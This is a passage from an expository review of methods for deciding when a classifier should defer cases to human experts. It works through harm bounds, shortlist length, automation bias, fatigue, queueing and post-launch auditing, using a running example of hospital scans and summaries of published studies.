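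This bound is loose. For the two-label list, it allows between 15 and 50 harmed patients. It allows up to 50 for the full list, which harms nobody, and up to 70 for a single label, which actually harms 50. The bound was also loose on real data, where the upper bound for the most accurate classifier in the 2024 experiments was about 23% at every threshold. With a full list, the formula gives the human's own error rate. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is often large and suggest looking for other assumptions that would narrow it.

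Measuring how people perform with the lists would also narrow the range of possible harm. Their proof first bounds the harm using people's error rate with the list, then replaces that with their error rate without it. In the imagined trial, readers make 14 errors on the 170 scans, so the two-label list harms between 15 and 29 patients. This range doesn't depend on either monotonicity assumption.

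### Choosing the length of the list

Under counterfactual monotonicity, longer lists never increase harm, so the hospital can use conformal risk control to choose the threshold. The first of two theorems by Straitouri and colleagues applies this method to the formula above, counting the next patient as harmed. With the 200 scans as the held-out sample, two-label lists give 16/201, or 8.0%, and three-label lists give 6/201, or 3.0%. A 5% limit therefore requires three labels, and a 1% limit requires all four.

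Every higher threshold also meets the limit, so the hospital can choose the most accurate one in the permitted range. A corollary describes this range as all the thresholds that meet the limit. That claim is too strong because the guarantee holds only on average over possible samples.

If the hospital accepts only interventional monotonicity, it has to control the upper bound instead. As lists grow longer, the first part of this bound falls but the second part rises. Straitouri and colleagues therefore split the limit in two. They use one share in the first theorem to set a minimum threshold. They use the rest in the second theorem, which applies the same counting rule in reverse, to set a maximum. Any threshold between the minimum and maximum is acceptable.

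The method may not accept any list length. In the example, lists of two, three or four labels all need a harm limit of at least 52/201, or about 26%, so at a limit of 20% the method would reject even the full list. The hospital could still defer every case, because it knows without this calculation that a full list does no harm.

### What the harm limit costs

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet16H, a dataset of 32,431 answers from 145 people who labeled noisy versions of 1,200 photographs without help. Each image had 16 possible labels, and five classifiers produced the shortlists. On the noisiest images tested, the classifiers were right 69% to 85% of the time, compared with 77% for simulated human experts.

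These people had never seen the lists, so a statistical model simulated their choices based on how often they confused one category with another. The harm figures used their real answers, but also relied on counterfactual monotonicity. Straitouri and colleagues set the thresholds on a tenth of the images, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits, using limits of 1% and 5%.

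Every system except the one that offered the full list caused some harm. The thresholds that the method permitted usually kept harm within the limit, but the method often excluded others that would have done so too. It excluded fewer of these when the sample was larger.

The most accurate systems exceeded the 1% harm limit, so a hospital that chose list lengths for accuracy alone would have broken it. The excess may have been small, since according to the paper, thresholds with harm close to 1% were the most accurate. On easier images, where people were right 86% or 90% of the time on their own, maximizing accuracy conflicted very little with limiting harm.

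The follow-up data from 2,751 participants provided real answers to replace the simulated accuracy. Real and simulated accuracy differed somewhat, but the trade-off remained. Harm was still calculated with the formula, so neither test directly observed a shortlist turning someone's correct answer into a wrong one.

A shortlist can omit the correct label, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested an "Other" option that let people choose a label that wasn't listed. People were less accurate with this option than when they had to choose from the list, across all the competitive thresholds. This doesn't settle which version does less harm, because the option might save some correct answers that a strict list would forbid, while also letting people reject lists that contain the correct label. The participants also weren't specialists, so doctors might use the option better.

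The same study used counterfactual monotonicity to find the most accurate list length with fewer answers. Under this assumption, someone who is right with one list would also be right with any shorter list that contains the true label, and someone who is wrong with a list that contains it would also be wrong with any longer one. Each answer settles about half of the remaining thresholds, so covering all 120 thresholds once takes roughly seven answers instead of 120.

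This shortcut clearly reduced regret in tests on the human data, which Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez regard as a sign that the assumption may approximately hold. The evidence is weak because they also found that performance declined only gradually as violations became more common, so the method could have done well even if the assumption were false for some people.

A list doesn't have to appear on every case. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, train a rule that shows people extra information, such as a model's prediction, only when it should improve their decisions. For each kind of case, the rule estimates how much the information lowers people's error rate and shows it if the reduction exceeds a threshold $k$. Compared with never showing anything, the error rate can rise by at most

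$$\sqrt{B}\,e-kB,$$

where $B$ is the share of cases with the information shown and $e$ is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimates. If the rule shows it on a quarter of cases, with $e$ and $k$ both 0.1, the error rate can rise by at most 2.5 percentage points. This is a limit on the net change, so it doesn't limit counterfactual harm.

In two user studies, results were sometimes better when the rule determined when to show the information than when people could ask for it, but the advantage depended on the task. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may follow advice less when they haven't requested it.

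### When the human writes the first list

So far the classifier has made the list and the human has chosen from it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, a doctor first lists the plausible diagnoses, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The aim is to make the final list as short as possible on average while meeting the two requirements described earlier. The AI must drop a correct diagnosis from the doctor's list with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and add a correct diagnosis the doctor missed with probability at least $1-\delta$.

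The best solution has two thresholds. With $p(y\mid x)$ as the probability that diagnosis $y$ is true, the final list contains every $y$ for which

$$1-p(y\mid x)\le\begin{cases} b & \text{if the human listed } y,\\ a & \text{if not.}\end{cases}$$

Keeping another of the doctor's diagnoses lengthens the list by one and reduces the chance of dropping the correct diagnosis by the probability that the one kept is correct. The AI should therefore keep the most probable ones, down to some cutoff. The same reasoning applies to adding diagnoses the doctor didn't list, but this needs a separate cutoff because it serves a different requirement.

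The theorem assumes that the doctor's list is a function of the recorded data. If the doctor also has information outside that data, the list is evidence about the diagnosis, and the best probabilities would take the list into account. Poor probabilities make the lists longer than necessary, but the guarantees below still hold.

Suppose the hospital sets the cutoffs using 28 past cases, each with a doctor's list, a verified diagnosis and the classifier's probability for that diagnosis. The doctor's list included the true diagnosis in 19 cases and missed it in nine. The hospital wants to drop at most 10% of the correct diagnoses on the doctors' lists and recover at least 70% of the missed ones.

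For the first requirement, the hospital takes the second-lowest probability among the 19 cases, say 3%. The AI then keeps any diagnosis on the doctor's list that it gives a probability of at least 3%. If cases are exchangeable, the next true diagnosis that a doctor lists is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The AI drops it only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of happening. For the second requirement, the hospital takes the third-lowest probability among the nine, say 20%. The next missed diagnosis has a 3/10, or 30%, chance of falling below this.

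Now a doctor lists pneumonia and bronchitis for a new patient. The classifier gives pneumonia 55%, pulmonary embolism 25%, heart failure 18% and bronchitis 2%. The AI keeps pneumonia, drops bronchitis and adds embolism. It leaves out heart failure because a diagnosis the doctor didn't list needs 20% to be added, although one the doctor did list needs only 3% to stay.

In general, $b$ is the $1-\varepsilon$ quantile of the values of $1-p$ for true diagnoses that doctors listed, and $a$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile for those they missed. Each calculation includes one extra, infinite value to allow for the next patient. A very good doctor misses few diagnoses, which leaves few cases for setting $a$. With fewer than three missed diagnoses and a 70% target, $a$ is infinite, so the AI adds every possible diagnosis.

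On the noisiest ImageNet16H photographs, people's most common answer was right 72% of the time. With a 5% limit on dropping a correct answer and a 70% target for recovering the true label when people missed it, the revised lists contained the true label 88% of the time and averaged 1.36 labels. The classifier alone needed an average of 1.48 labels to reach the same 88%. The paper's table gives $\delta$ as 0.70, which would mean a recovery target of 30%, but the results fit a 70% target: $0.95\times0.72+0.70\times0.28=0.88$.

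The human list of the two most common answers contained the correct label 80% of the time. The revision raised this to 90% and shortened the average list to 1.49 labels. Because both baselines pool several people's answers, the harm limit covers what the group got right but may not cover what an individual member would have got right alone.

A test on synthetic patient records used a rule-based diagnostic program in place of a doctor, and the program's top diagnosis was correct 71% of the time. After GPT-5 revised the program's lists of possible diagnoses, they included the correct one 91% of the time and averaged 1.59 diagnoses. With the weaker GPT-4o, the lists included the correct diagnosis 90% of the time but averaged 2.84 diagnoses.

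### Adjusting as people change

The cutoffs lose their guarantee if people change how they write lists. A doctor who finds that the AI removes implausible diagnoses might start listing more of them. An online version of the method therefore updates the cutoffs as cases arrive. Whenever the human's list contained the truth,

$$b\;\leftarrow\;b+\eta\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{AI dropped it}\}-\varepsilon\big),$$

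where $\eta$ is the step size. When the human missed the truth, $a$ changes in the same way, with failures to add it and $\delta$ in place of the corresponding terms.

With $\eta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.10$, dropping a correct diagnosis raises $b$ by 0.045, so the AI removes less in later cases. Keeping one lowers $b$ by 0.005, so nine successes offset one mistake. After 1,000 cases in which the human listed the correct diagnosis, the share of those diagnoses that the AI dropped is guaranteed to be within 2.1 percentage points of 10%. A step size of 0.01 would keep the cutoff steadier but widen this margin to about 10 percentage points.

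The guarantee requires no assumption about the people or the order of cases, but the hospital must learn the true diagnosis after each case. It also covers only the long-run share, so the AI could drop several correct diagnoses in a row and make up for them with later patients.

Noorani and colleagues extended the online method to the conversations of several rounds described earlier, with the user's own rule for when the human counts as having had the answer. If the AI's list lacks the truth in any round where the rule applies, the whole problem counts as one harm error. The thresholds stay fixed during a conversation and change only once the truth is known. Over $T$ problems, the share with a harm error is at most

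$$\varepsilon+\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T},$$

and a similar bound holds for failures to recover a missed answer. The proof requires that whenever the rule applies in hindsight, it also applied at the time, since the AI can't respond to a condition that emerges later.

Straitouri and colleagues limit harm as a share of all cases, as does the multi-round method. The single-round method limits it as a share of only the cases where the human's list included the correct answer.

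The choice of denominator matters most when the human is often wrong. If the human is right in only a quarter of cases, a limit of 5% of all cases would let the system turn one in five of their correct answers into errors. A limit of 5% of the human's correct answers would allow one in twenty, or 1.25% of all cases.

The methods also differ in what they count as harm. Straitouri and colleagues count wrong final answers, whereas the other two methods count correct labels missing from the AI's list. A person who is free to ignore the list can still give the right answer when the list omits it, or abandon the right answer even when the list includes it.

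### Fifty people counting shapes

Noorani and colleagues measured how often this happens in an experiment with 50 people and 1,000 problems. Each participant saw a cluttered image for one second and estimated the number of triangles, squares or stars as a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI that had received a very noisy copy of the image then showed its own list. The participant saw the image again for half a second, revised the range, received another list and gave a final range.

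Participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions of the AI. Version A allowed harm errors on up to 5% of problems and failures to recover a missed answer on up to 50%. Version B raised the harm limit to 30%, and version C raised the limit on failed recoveries to 70%. Compared with version A, people abandoned correct answers more often with B and recovered missed answers less often with C. A simulation with language models playing both roles showed the same pattern.

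Individual errors had a large effect. With version A, people whose first range was correct abandoned the answer in 35.3% of trials with a harm error and 5.1% of trials without one. With version B, people who had missed the answer recovered it in 35.8% of trials when the AI listed it and 6.4% when it did not. These comparisons may overstate the AI's influence, because images that were difficult for the AI may also have made people less sure of their answers. The comparison between versions avoids this problem, but has only about 17 people in each group.

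People can lose correct answers even when the AI meets the harm limit. Suppose they start with the right answer on 60 of 100 problems, and the AI makes a harm error on five of those. At version A's rates, they would lose about 1.8 correct answers after harm errors and 2.8 on the other 55 problems, where the AI kept their right answer on the shortlist. Some people might have changed their minds after a second look at the image even without the AI, but the experiment had no group working alone, so we can't tell how many.

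## Testing how people decide the cases handed to them

Every guarantee for deferral so far assumes that people decide a deferred case exactly as they would have decided it alone. The hospital measured its reader's 75% accuracy on group C while the reader worked through all 1,000 scans without a classifier. After launch, the same reader would see only the 200 scans in group C and would know the classifier had been unsure about each one.

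Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, point out that most evaluations rely on this assumption without testing it. Researchers collect people's answers and a model's answers separately, then calculate how well the two would have performed together.

### How far accuracy can fall

Let $h_d$ be the human's accuracy on deferred cases once the system is running, while $h$ remains their accuracy when working alone. The choice of decider now depends on whether $h_d$ exceeds the classifier's accuracy $m$. In group C the classifier is right 60% of the time, so deferral no longer improves accuracy if the reader's accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. Each percentage point lost within that range means two fewer correct readings. If a review counts as 5% of the harm of a misreading, the break-even point rises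 to 65%.

A fall in accuracy also means that harm against the human alone is no longer zero on deferred cases. A deferred patient comes out worse if the reader would have been right alone but is wrong under deferral. Call the probability of this $q_{\text{change}}$. Then

$$\text{harm}=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)\,q_{\text{human}}+r\,q_{\text{change}}\big],\qquad \max\{0,\,h-h_d\}\le q_{\text{change}}\le\min\{h,\,1-h_d\}.$$

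For group C this gives:

| Accuracy when deferred | Correct readings, all 1,000 scans | Gain over automating C | Patients harmed in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 885 | 30 | 0 to 50 |
| 70% | 875 | 20 | 10 to 60 |
| 65% | 865 | 10 | 20 to 70 |
| 60% | 855 | 0 | 30 to 80 |
| 55% | 845 | −10 | 40 to 90 |

These patients are in addition to the 45 harmed in groups A and B. The first row shows that patients can be harmed even if accuracy is unchanged, because the reader might make the same number of mistakes on different patients.

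More deferral can therefore add harm, and deferring every case no longer guarantees zero harm. Under the 2% limit, the hospital automated only group A. This harmed 15 patients, five fewer than the limit allows. If accuracy on the 500 deferred scans fell by more than one percentage point, the hospital would exceed the limit.

With a harm aversion of 1, the break-even accuracy for group C depends on how many answers change. It is 55% if deferral only turns right answers into wrong ones, and 67.5% if the reader's mistakes under deferral overlap as little as possible with the mistakes they make when working alone.

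### An unusual mix of cases

Deferral rules do not hand people a representative sample of cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three common rules on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer a tenth of all images, the rules deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. If about 3% of the test images also showed a collapsed lung, such images would make up roughly 12% to 15% of those deferred. In other tasks, the researchers removed most examples of one class from the training data, and that class sometimes made up about 90% of the deferred cases.

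They also tested how an uneven mix of classes affects people's accuracy. 226 online participants each sorted 150 deferred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants were randomly assigned to groups in which smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the images. They correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when the mix was even and 62% when smooth galaxies dominated. Non-smooth galaxies showed the same pattern. Because participants in the uneven groups mostly saw the class they did worse on, their overall accuracy was 65% or 66%, compared with 75% for the even mix.

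This is the opposite of a well-known effect in visual search, where people such as airport screeners tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, people who switched to the other answer were right less often after longer runs. That analysis was exploratory, and the participants were not experts and received no feedback. Nobody warned them about the mix, and the researchers propose such a warning as one remedy.

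If the hospital's reader lost 10 points of accuracy in the same way, deferring group C would still add correct readings, but 10 instead of 30.

### Knowing that the machine declined

People who know that a classifier deferred a case to them might concentrate harder, or might treat the deferral as a hint about the answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 wildlife-camera photographs that a model had deferred. Each photograph came with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

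People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note about deferral. The researchers suspect that the note made people expect a difficult photograph and look more carefully. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over photographs with and without the note. Without the note, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so correct predictions could improve fewer answers.

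People's results on the photographs without a message don't quite show how they would do alone, because the same participants had just practised with the model and were seeing its messages on other photographs. Bondi and colleagues also expect the pattern to vary with the task and people's expertise.

Jabbour and colleagues made a more direct comparison with work done alone. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure who were described in an online survey. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each illness had its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or only some. In the second group, the system withheld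 predictions that were mostly wrong and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

The results for the illnesses with mostly wrong predictions were:

| | Without AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Accuracy was still seven points lower than without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was significant. If the estimates are right, for at least 11 of every 100 needed treatments, clinicians would have given the treatment without AI but missed it after the system deferred.

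One possible reason is that clinicians still saw predictions for the patient's other illnesses. They may have thought more about those, or taken a missing prediction as a sign that the illness was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test this difference. The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness could also explain part of the change.

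A hospital that defers a whole scan avoids the problem of partial advice. It still has to choose what to tell the person reading it, and these two experiments suggest different answers about whether announcing a deferral is safe. The hospital should also record misses and false alarms separately, since accuracy may barely change when one type of error replaces the other.

### Tired readers

People's accuracy also changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of normal mammograms early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning. The best rule compares the classifier's accuracy with the human's at that moment, so it may give a scan to the human at nine o'clock and leave an identical one to the classifier at noon.

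Mou and colleagues trained such a rule on simulated people and tested it on real answers from three people who had each labelled 200 small photographs. It did 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points better than a rule that ignored time, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These people had labelled every photograph without a classifier, so the test captures changes over time but not the effects of deferral. The method also learns how the human is doing only from deferred cases, so a system that rarely defers to a tired person may not detect when that person has recovered.

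*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models tiredness as depending on how many cases the system has already deferred. Each deferral then reduces the person's accuracy on later ones, an effect the ordinary rule leaves out. Suppose that reading one more scan lowers the reader's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on each of the next 150 deferred scans. The expected loss is 0.15 correct readings, which cancels the entire expected gain from deferring one scan in group C. The researchers simulated the fatigue curves, so their results show how to respond to tiredness but not how quickly real readers tire.

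Deferral can also make readers less tired. Reading 200 scans instead of all 1,000 leaves more time for each one, so $h_d$ could be higher than $h$. This depends on how much the hospital cuts its staff and how tiring it is to read only difficult scans.

### Queues

A deferred case may have to wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats this as part of the price of a review. If $b$ cases are already waiting, adding another raises the expected cost of later waiting by some amount $w(b)$. The paper assumes that experts are always right, so its rule defers when the classifier's chance of error, $1-m$, exceeds the review price plus $w(b)$. For a fallible human, the rule becomes

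$$h_d-m>c+w(b),$$

with all costs measured as fractions of a misreading. The longer the queue, the less confident the classifier has to be for automation to be the better choice.

Suppose reviews carry no penalty except delay, and each scan already in the queue adds delay as harmful as 0.01 misreadings. With a reader who is right 75% of the time, group C is worth deferring only while fewer than 15 scans are waiting. If tiredness lowers the reader's accuracy to 65%, the limit drops to five. For a perfect reader, it would be 40. The true limits are lower because a deferred scan can also delay the ones that arrive after it.

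A harmful social media post can do damage while it waits for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows why fixed thresholds work badly when the numbers of posts and moderators fluctuate. A fixed threshold sends too many posts to review at busy times and too few when moderators have time to catch more errors. The paper's rule sends a post to review only if the expected loss from deciding it automatically outweighs the delay, which the rule estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting.

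They compare each policy with a benchmark that accounts for the moderators' limited capacity. If posts stay in view for up to $\ell$ periods, the average excess loss of their rule grows no faster than $\sqrt{\ell}$, whereas the excess from using only AI or only humans can grow in proportion to $\ell$. They also assume that moderators always recognise the truth, so neither queueing model includes people who hurry and make more mistakes when the queue is long.

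### Loss of practice

Over months, readers who see fewer scans may lose some of their skill. The evidence comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, either before or after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

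*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill in a Norwegian trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that gain disappeared after adjusting for differences between the doctors.

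The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one, because its 95% confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. In both studies, the doctors also examined every patient, with or without AI's help. Under deferral, doctors would stop seeing easy cases, which could affect their skill differently.

### The test before launch

Before launch, the hospital can test two groups of readers on scans drawn from the same set of past cases with verified diagnoses. One group reads the ordinary mix of scans without a classifier. The other reads only the scans that the rule defers, with the message, pace and working hours planned for use after launch. If the hospital assigns readers to the groups at random, the difference in accuracy on the deferred scans estimates $h-h_d$.

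The test's size depends on how small a fall the hospital wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 150 readings of deferred scans in each group. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 in each group. These figures assume independent readings, so a test with only a few readers would need more readings.

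Comparing different readers gives only the net fall in accuracy, which is a lower bound on the harm. To see which answers change, the same person has to read the same scan both ways, several weeks apart. But people sometimes change their answers even when nothing else has changed. If a reader had an independent 75% chance of being right each time, about 38 of the 200 scans in group C would go from right to wrong by chance. Repeating a reading under the same conditions would show how much of the apparent harm is ordinary inconsistency.

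A short test also can't detect slow changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate a tool's effect on first use, the change as people get used to it, and the effect on their unaided work after they lose it. The hospital could adapt their design for deferral. Some people use the tool throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at staggered times. With five periods there are ten such schedules, so the trial needs at least ten readers. Switching the tool on or off at random for each case is simpler, but it can give a biased answer because earlier exposure to the tool affects how people decide cases without it. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

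The hospital should then recalibrate the threshold using the answers that people gave under deferral. If it limits harm, it must count every patient who comes out worse, whether their case was deferred or automated. This count can rise with the threshold, so the hospital needs Learn Then Test, which tests each threshold separately.

Separate tests are necessary for accuracy too, because changing the threshold changes the mix of cases that people see. Suppose readers are right on 66% of group C when they see nothing else, but on 75% when group B's easier scans are mixed in, and they are still right on 80% of group B. Deferring C alone then gives 735 + 132 = 867 correct readings, while deferring both groups gives 870. The hospital should therefore raise its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, although deferring C alone looked better in its old records, with 885 correct readings against 870.

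## Auditing harm in a running system

Once the hospital's system is live and defers group C, its log holds only one reading of each scan, the classifier's for 800 scans and the human's for the other 200. Later checks can still show how many of these readings were right, but measuring harm requires both the classifier's and the human's reading of the same scan.

### When the classifier's output is on file

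*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) evaluates deferral as a drug trial evaluates a drug. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the human decides and one if the classifier does. For example, an online platform that adds moderators to an automated filter can also run the filter on the deferred posts, so it knows both outcomes for those posts. The effect of deferring a case is then the same score of +1, −1 or 0 that some deferral rules learn to predict.

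In group C, the effect is +1 on 50 scans, −1 on 20 and 0 on 130, an average of 0.15. The 20 patients with an effect of −1 are exactly those harmed relative to using the classifier alone, and the hospital could identify them. The human readings come from real deferred cases, so the figures already include any effect of tiredness or an unusual mix of scans. The hospital only has to store the classifier's output on deferred scans, or keep the scans and the exact version of the model so that it can run the model on them later.

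Most evaluations report the system's accuracy minus the classifier's, here 88.5% − 85.5%, or 3 points. Palomba and colleagues show that this difference is the average effect of deferral on the deferred cases, here 15 points, multiplied by the deferral rate, 0.2, so it makes deferral look weak when the system defers few cases.

One study tested seven deferral systems on synthetic data and four real datasets of everyday photographs, galaxies, hate speech and chest X-rays, and examined the most accurate system for each dataset in detail. On the photographs, handing every case to humans raised accuracy by about 2 points, while handing over only the tenth that the system ranked highest for deferral raised accuracy on those cases by 26.5 points. On hate speech, the corresponding gains were 2 and 29.5 points. On the X-rays, the gain peaked at 21 points, when a fifth of the images were deferred.

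Galaxies were the exception, with deferral lowering accuracy when humans took more than about 30% of the images. Deferring 20% or 10% gave estimated gains of 7 and 10 points, but neither was statistically significant, and Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation there. That conclusion is too strong, because the data leave open whether deferring a few galaxies helps. The two p-values were 0.047 and 0.036, and they missed significance because the correction for 665 tests required a value below 0.000075.

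On the X-rays, deferral raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points, while the gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. The paper concludes that deferral benefits men but not women. However, it tests each effect only against zero, and that conclusion requires a test of the difference between the two effects.

### An estimate at the threshold

When a hospital introduces a classifier into work that people used to do, its log has the opposite gap, because no human has read the scans that the classifier now handles. To study how automation affected accuracy in this situation, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity, a method dating from 1960 that compares cases just either side of a cutoff. With a threshold of 0.70, a scan with confidence 0.701 goes to the classifier and one with 0.699 goes to the human, although the two scans hardly differ.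 If accuracy jumps at the threshold, the change of decider is the likely reason.

The method rests on a continuity assumption. Let $m(k)$ be the classifier's accuracy on scans with confidence $k$, and $h_d(k)$ the human's accuracy on such scans when the system defers them. Neither may change abruptly at the threshold $t$. Then

$$\lim_{k\uparrow t}\text{accuracy}(k)-\lim_{k\downarrow t}\text{accuracy}(k)=h_d(t)-m(t).$$

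The hospital's three confidence levels are too coarse for this, so suppose that a new version of the classifier produces a continuous range and that the log shows:

| Confidence | Decider | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Human | 72% |
| 0.65 | Human | 74% |
| 0.75 | Classifier | 75% |
| 0.80 | Classifier | 80% |

Extending each line to the threshold of 0.70 gives an accuracy of 76% for the human and 70% for the classifier. Deferral therefore raises accuracy by an estimated 6 percentage points at the threshold, so the hospital should probably raise the threshold a little. This estimate doesn't apply to scans with confidence of 0.96, which are most of what the hospital automates. It is also a net figure, equal to the rate at which only the human is right minus the rate at which only the classifier is right. With these accuracies, the rate at which only the human is right could be anything from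 6% to 30%.

This method also needs a lot of data. With 200 scans on each side of the threshold, a plain comparison of averages has a standard error of about 4.4 points, and fitting a line on each side roughly doubles it. An estimated jump of 6 points would be statistically significant only with around 1,700 scans on each side, all fairly close to the threshold.

Continuity can fail if something else changes at the same score. For example, if technicians repeat every scan with confidence below 0.70, the human sees better images than the classifier did, and the jump combines the effect of deferral with the effect of better images. Data can refute the continuity assumption but can't confirm it. Palomba and colleagues also assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, which fails when readers get tired or see a lopsided mix of cases. The 6 points might shrink once the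 hospital raised its threshold. Since $h_d$ is accuracy under deferral, it may differ from the human's accuracy when working alone.

On the synthetic data the method behaved as it should. The estimated effect of deferring at the threshold ranged from −36 points when the system automated 20% of cases to +49 when it automated 60%. It was indistinguishable from zero at 40% and 50%, where the system's accuracy peaked. On the real datasets most estimates were not significant. Palomba and colleagues suggest this was because the test sets were small and the human and the classifier were about equally good near many of the thresholds. One clear exception was a hate-speech system that automated 90% of posts, for which the estimated effect was +35 points.

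### Sending a sample to both deciders

To measure harm relative to the human across all automated scans, the hospital needs human readings of some of them. It can choose automated scans at random and have a human read each one without seeing the classifier's answer. If it does this for 80 of its 800 automated scans, it should find 4 or 5 harmful cases, and multiplying that count by ten gives an estimate of the total, which is 45.

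The hospital has to choose randomly which scans to audit. Auditing only scans that lead to complaints is a poor substitute, because a patient whom the classifier wrongly cleared may not find out for years. The hospital can sample some groups more heavily if it weights the results. If it audits 10% of group A and 30% of group B, each harmful case it finds in A counts as ten and each one in B as three and a third.

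How many scans it needs depends on what it means by detecting a harm rate of 2%:

| Aim, if the true rate is 2% of all patients | Scans read by both |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one harmful case | 149 |
| An estimate accurate to about one percentage point | 750 |
| An 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 1% | 900 |

These numbers are for a sample drawn from all scans. If deferral does no harm, the hospital can sample only automated scans, where the same 45 or 20 patients make up a larger share. The 20 patients are 2% of all patients but 2.5% of the 800 with automated scans, so 119 scans are enough for the first aim.

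Verified diagnoses are often the expensive part of an audit, but they are needed only for scans on which the two readings differ, because only those cases can be harmful. In groups A and B, the readings differ on 135 of the 800 scans, or about one in six. If the hospital already knows every diagnosis, it can save human time. Only the classifier's 65 errors can be harmful, so the hospital could give a reader those 65 scans, hidden among scans that the classifier read correctly, and count how many of the 65 the reader gets right. In practice, the diagnoses are rarely complete. Patients whom the classifier cleared tend to have no further tests, so its misses are the errors least likely to be discovered.

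A reader who knows that a scan belongs to an audit may look harder than usual, which would inflate the measured harm. Mixing the sampled scans into the ordinary queue helps, though the mix of scans still differs from what the reader would see without the classifier. The hospital can still correct the classifier's mistakes during the audit by waiting for both readings and resolving any disagreement before telling the patient, as long as the log keeps the two original answers.

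### What a classifier would have predicted

Sometimes the classifier's answer on a deferred case is also unavailable because the vendor doesn't disclose it. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) describe an image-recognition service with a free version that declines hard images and a paid version that answers everything. A customer who has tried two free versions wants to know which paid one is better. The paper calls the missing quantity the counterfactual score, which is the accuracy a classifier would have had if it had not been allowed to abstain.

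The score can be worked out from the visible answers under two conditions. The test data must be independent of the training data, so that, for a given input, whether the classifier abstains carries no information about whether it would have been right. And every input must have at least some small chance of getting an answer. Suppose the vendor's product reveals its reading on a random tenth of group C, or 20 scans, and is right on 12. Each of those stands for ten, so the estimated score is

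$$\frac{480+255+12/0.1}{1{,}000}=85.5\%,$$

which matches the full records. The accuracy on the automated scans alone, 91.9%, would have been a misleading guide. Choe and colleagues go on to combine this kind of weighting with a model that predicts the score from the input, using what statisticians call a doubly robust estimator.

If the classifier always abstains on group C, the second condition fails, and no amount of data helps. The classifier could be right on all 200 of those scans or on none, so its score could be anywhere from 73.5% to 93.5%. Choe and colleagues argue that in safety-critical uses, regulators may have to require classifiers to answer some randomly chosen cases on which they would otherwise abstain. Palomba and colleagues object that choosing at random who decides a patient's case would be impractical and perhaps unethical. But the vendor can randomise which answers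 it discloses and leave the decision with the human. Double reading of automated scans works the same way.

### When the decision changes the outcome

All of these methods need a correct answer that doesn't depend on who decides, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. But when a doctor chooses a treatment or a judge detains a defendant, the decision changes what happens next. Nobody finds out whether the detained defendant would have committed a crime if released, and asking a second judge wouldn't reveal it.

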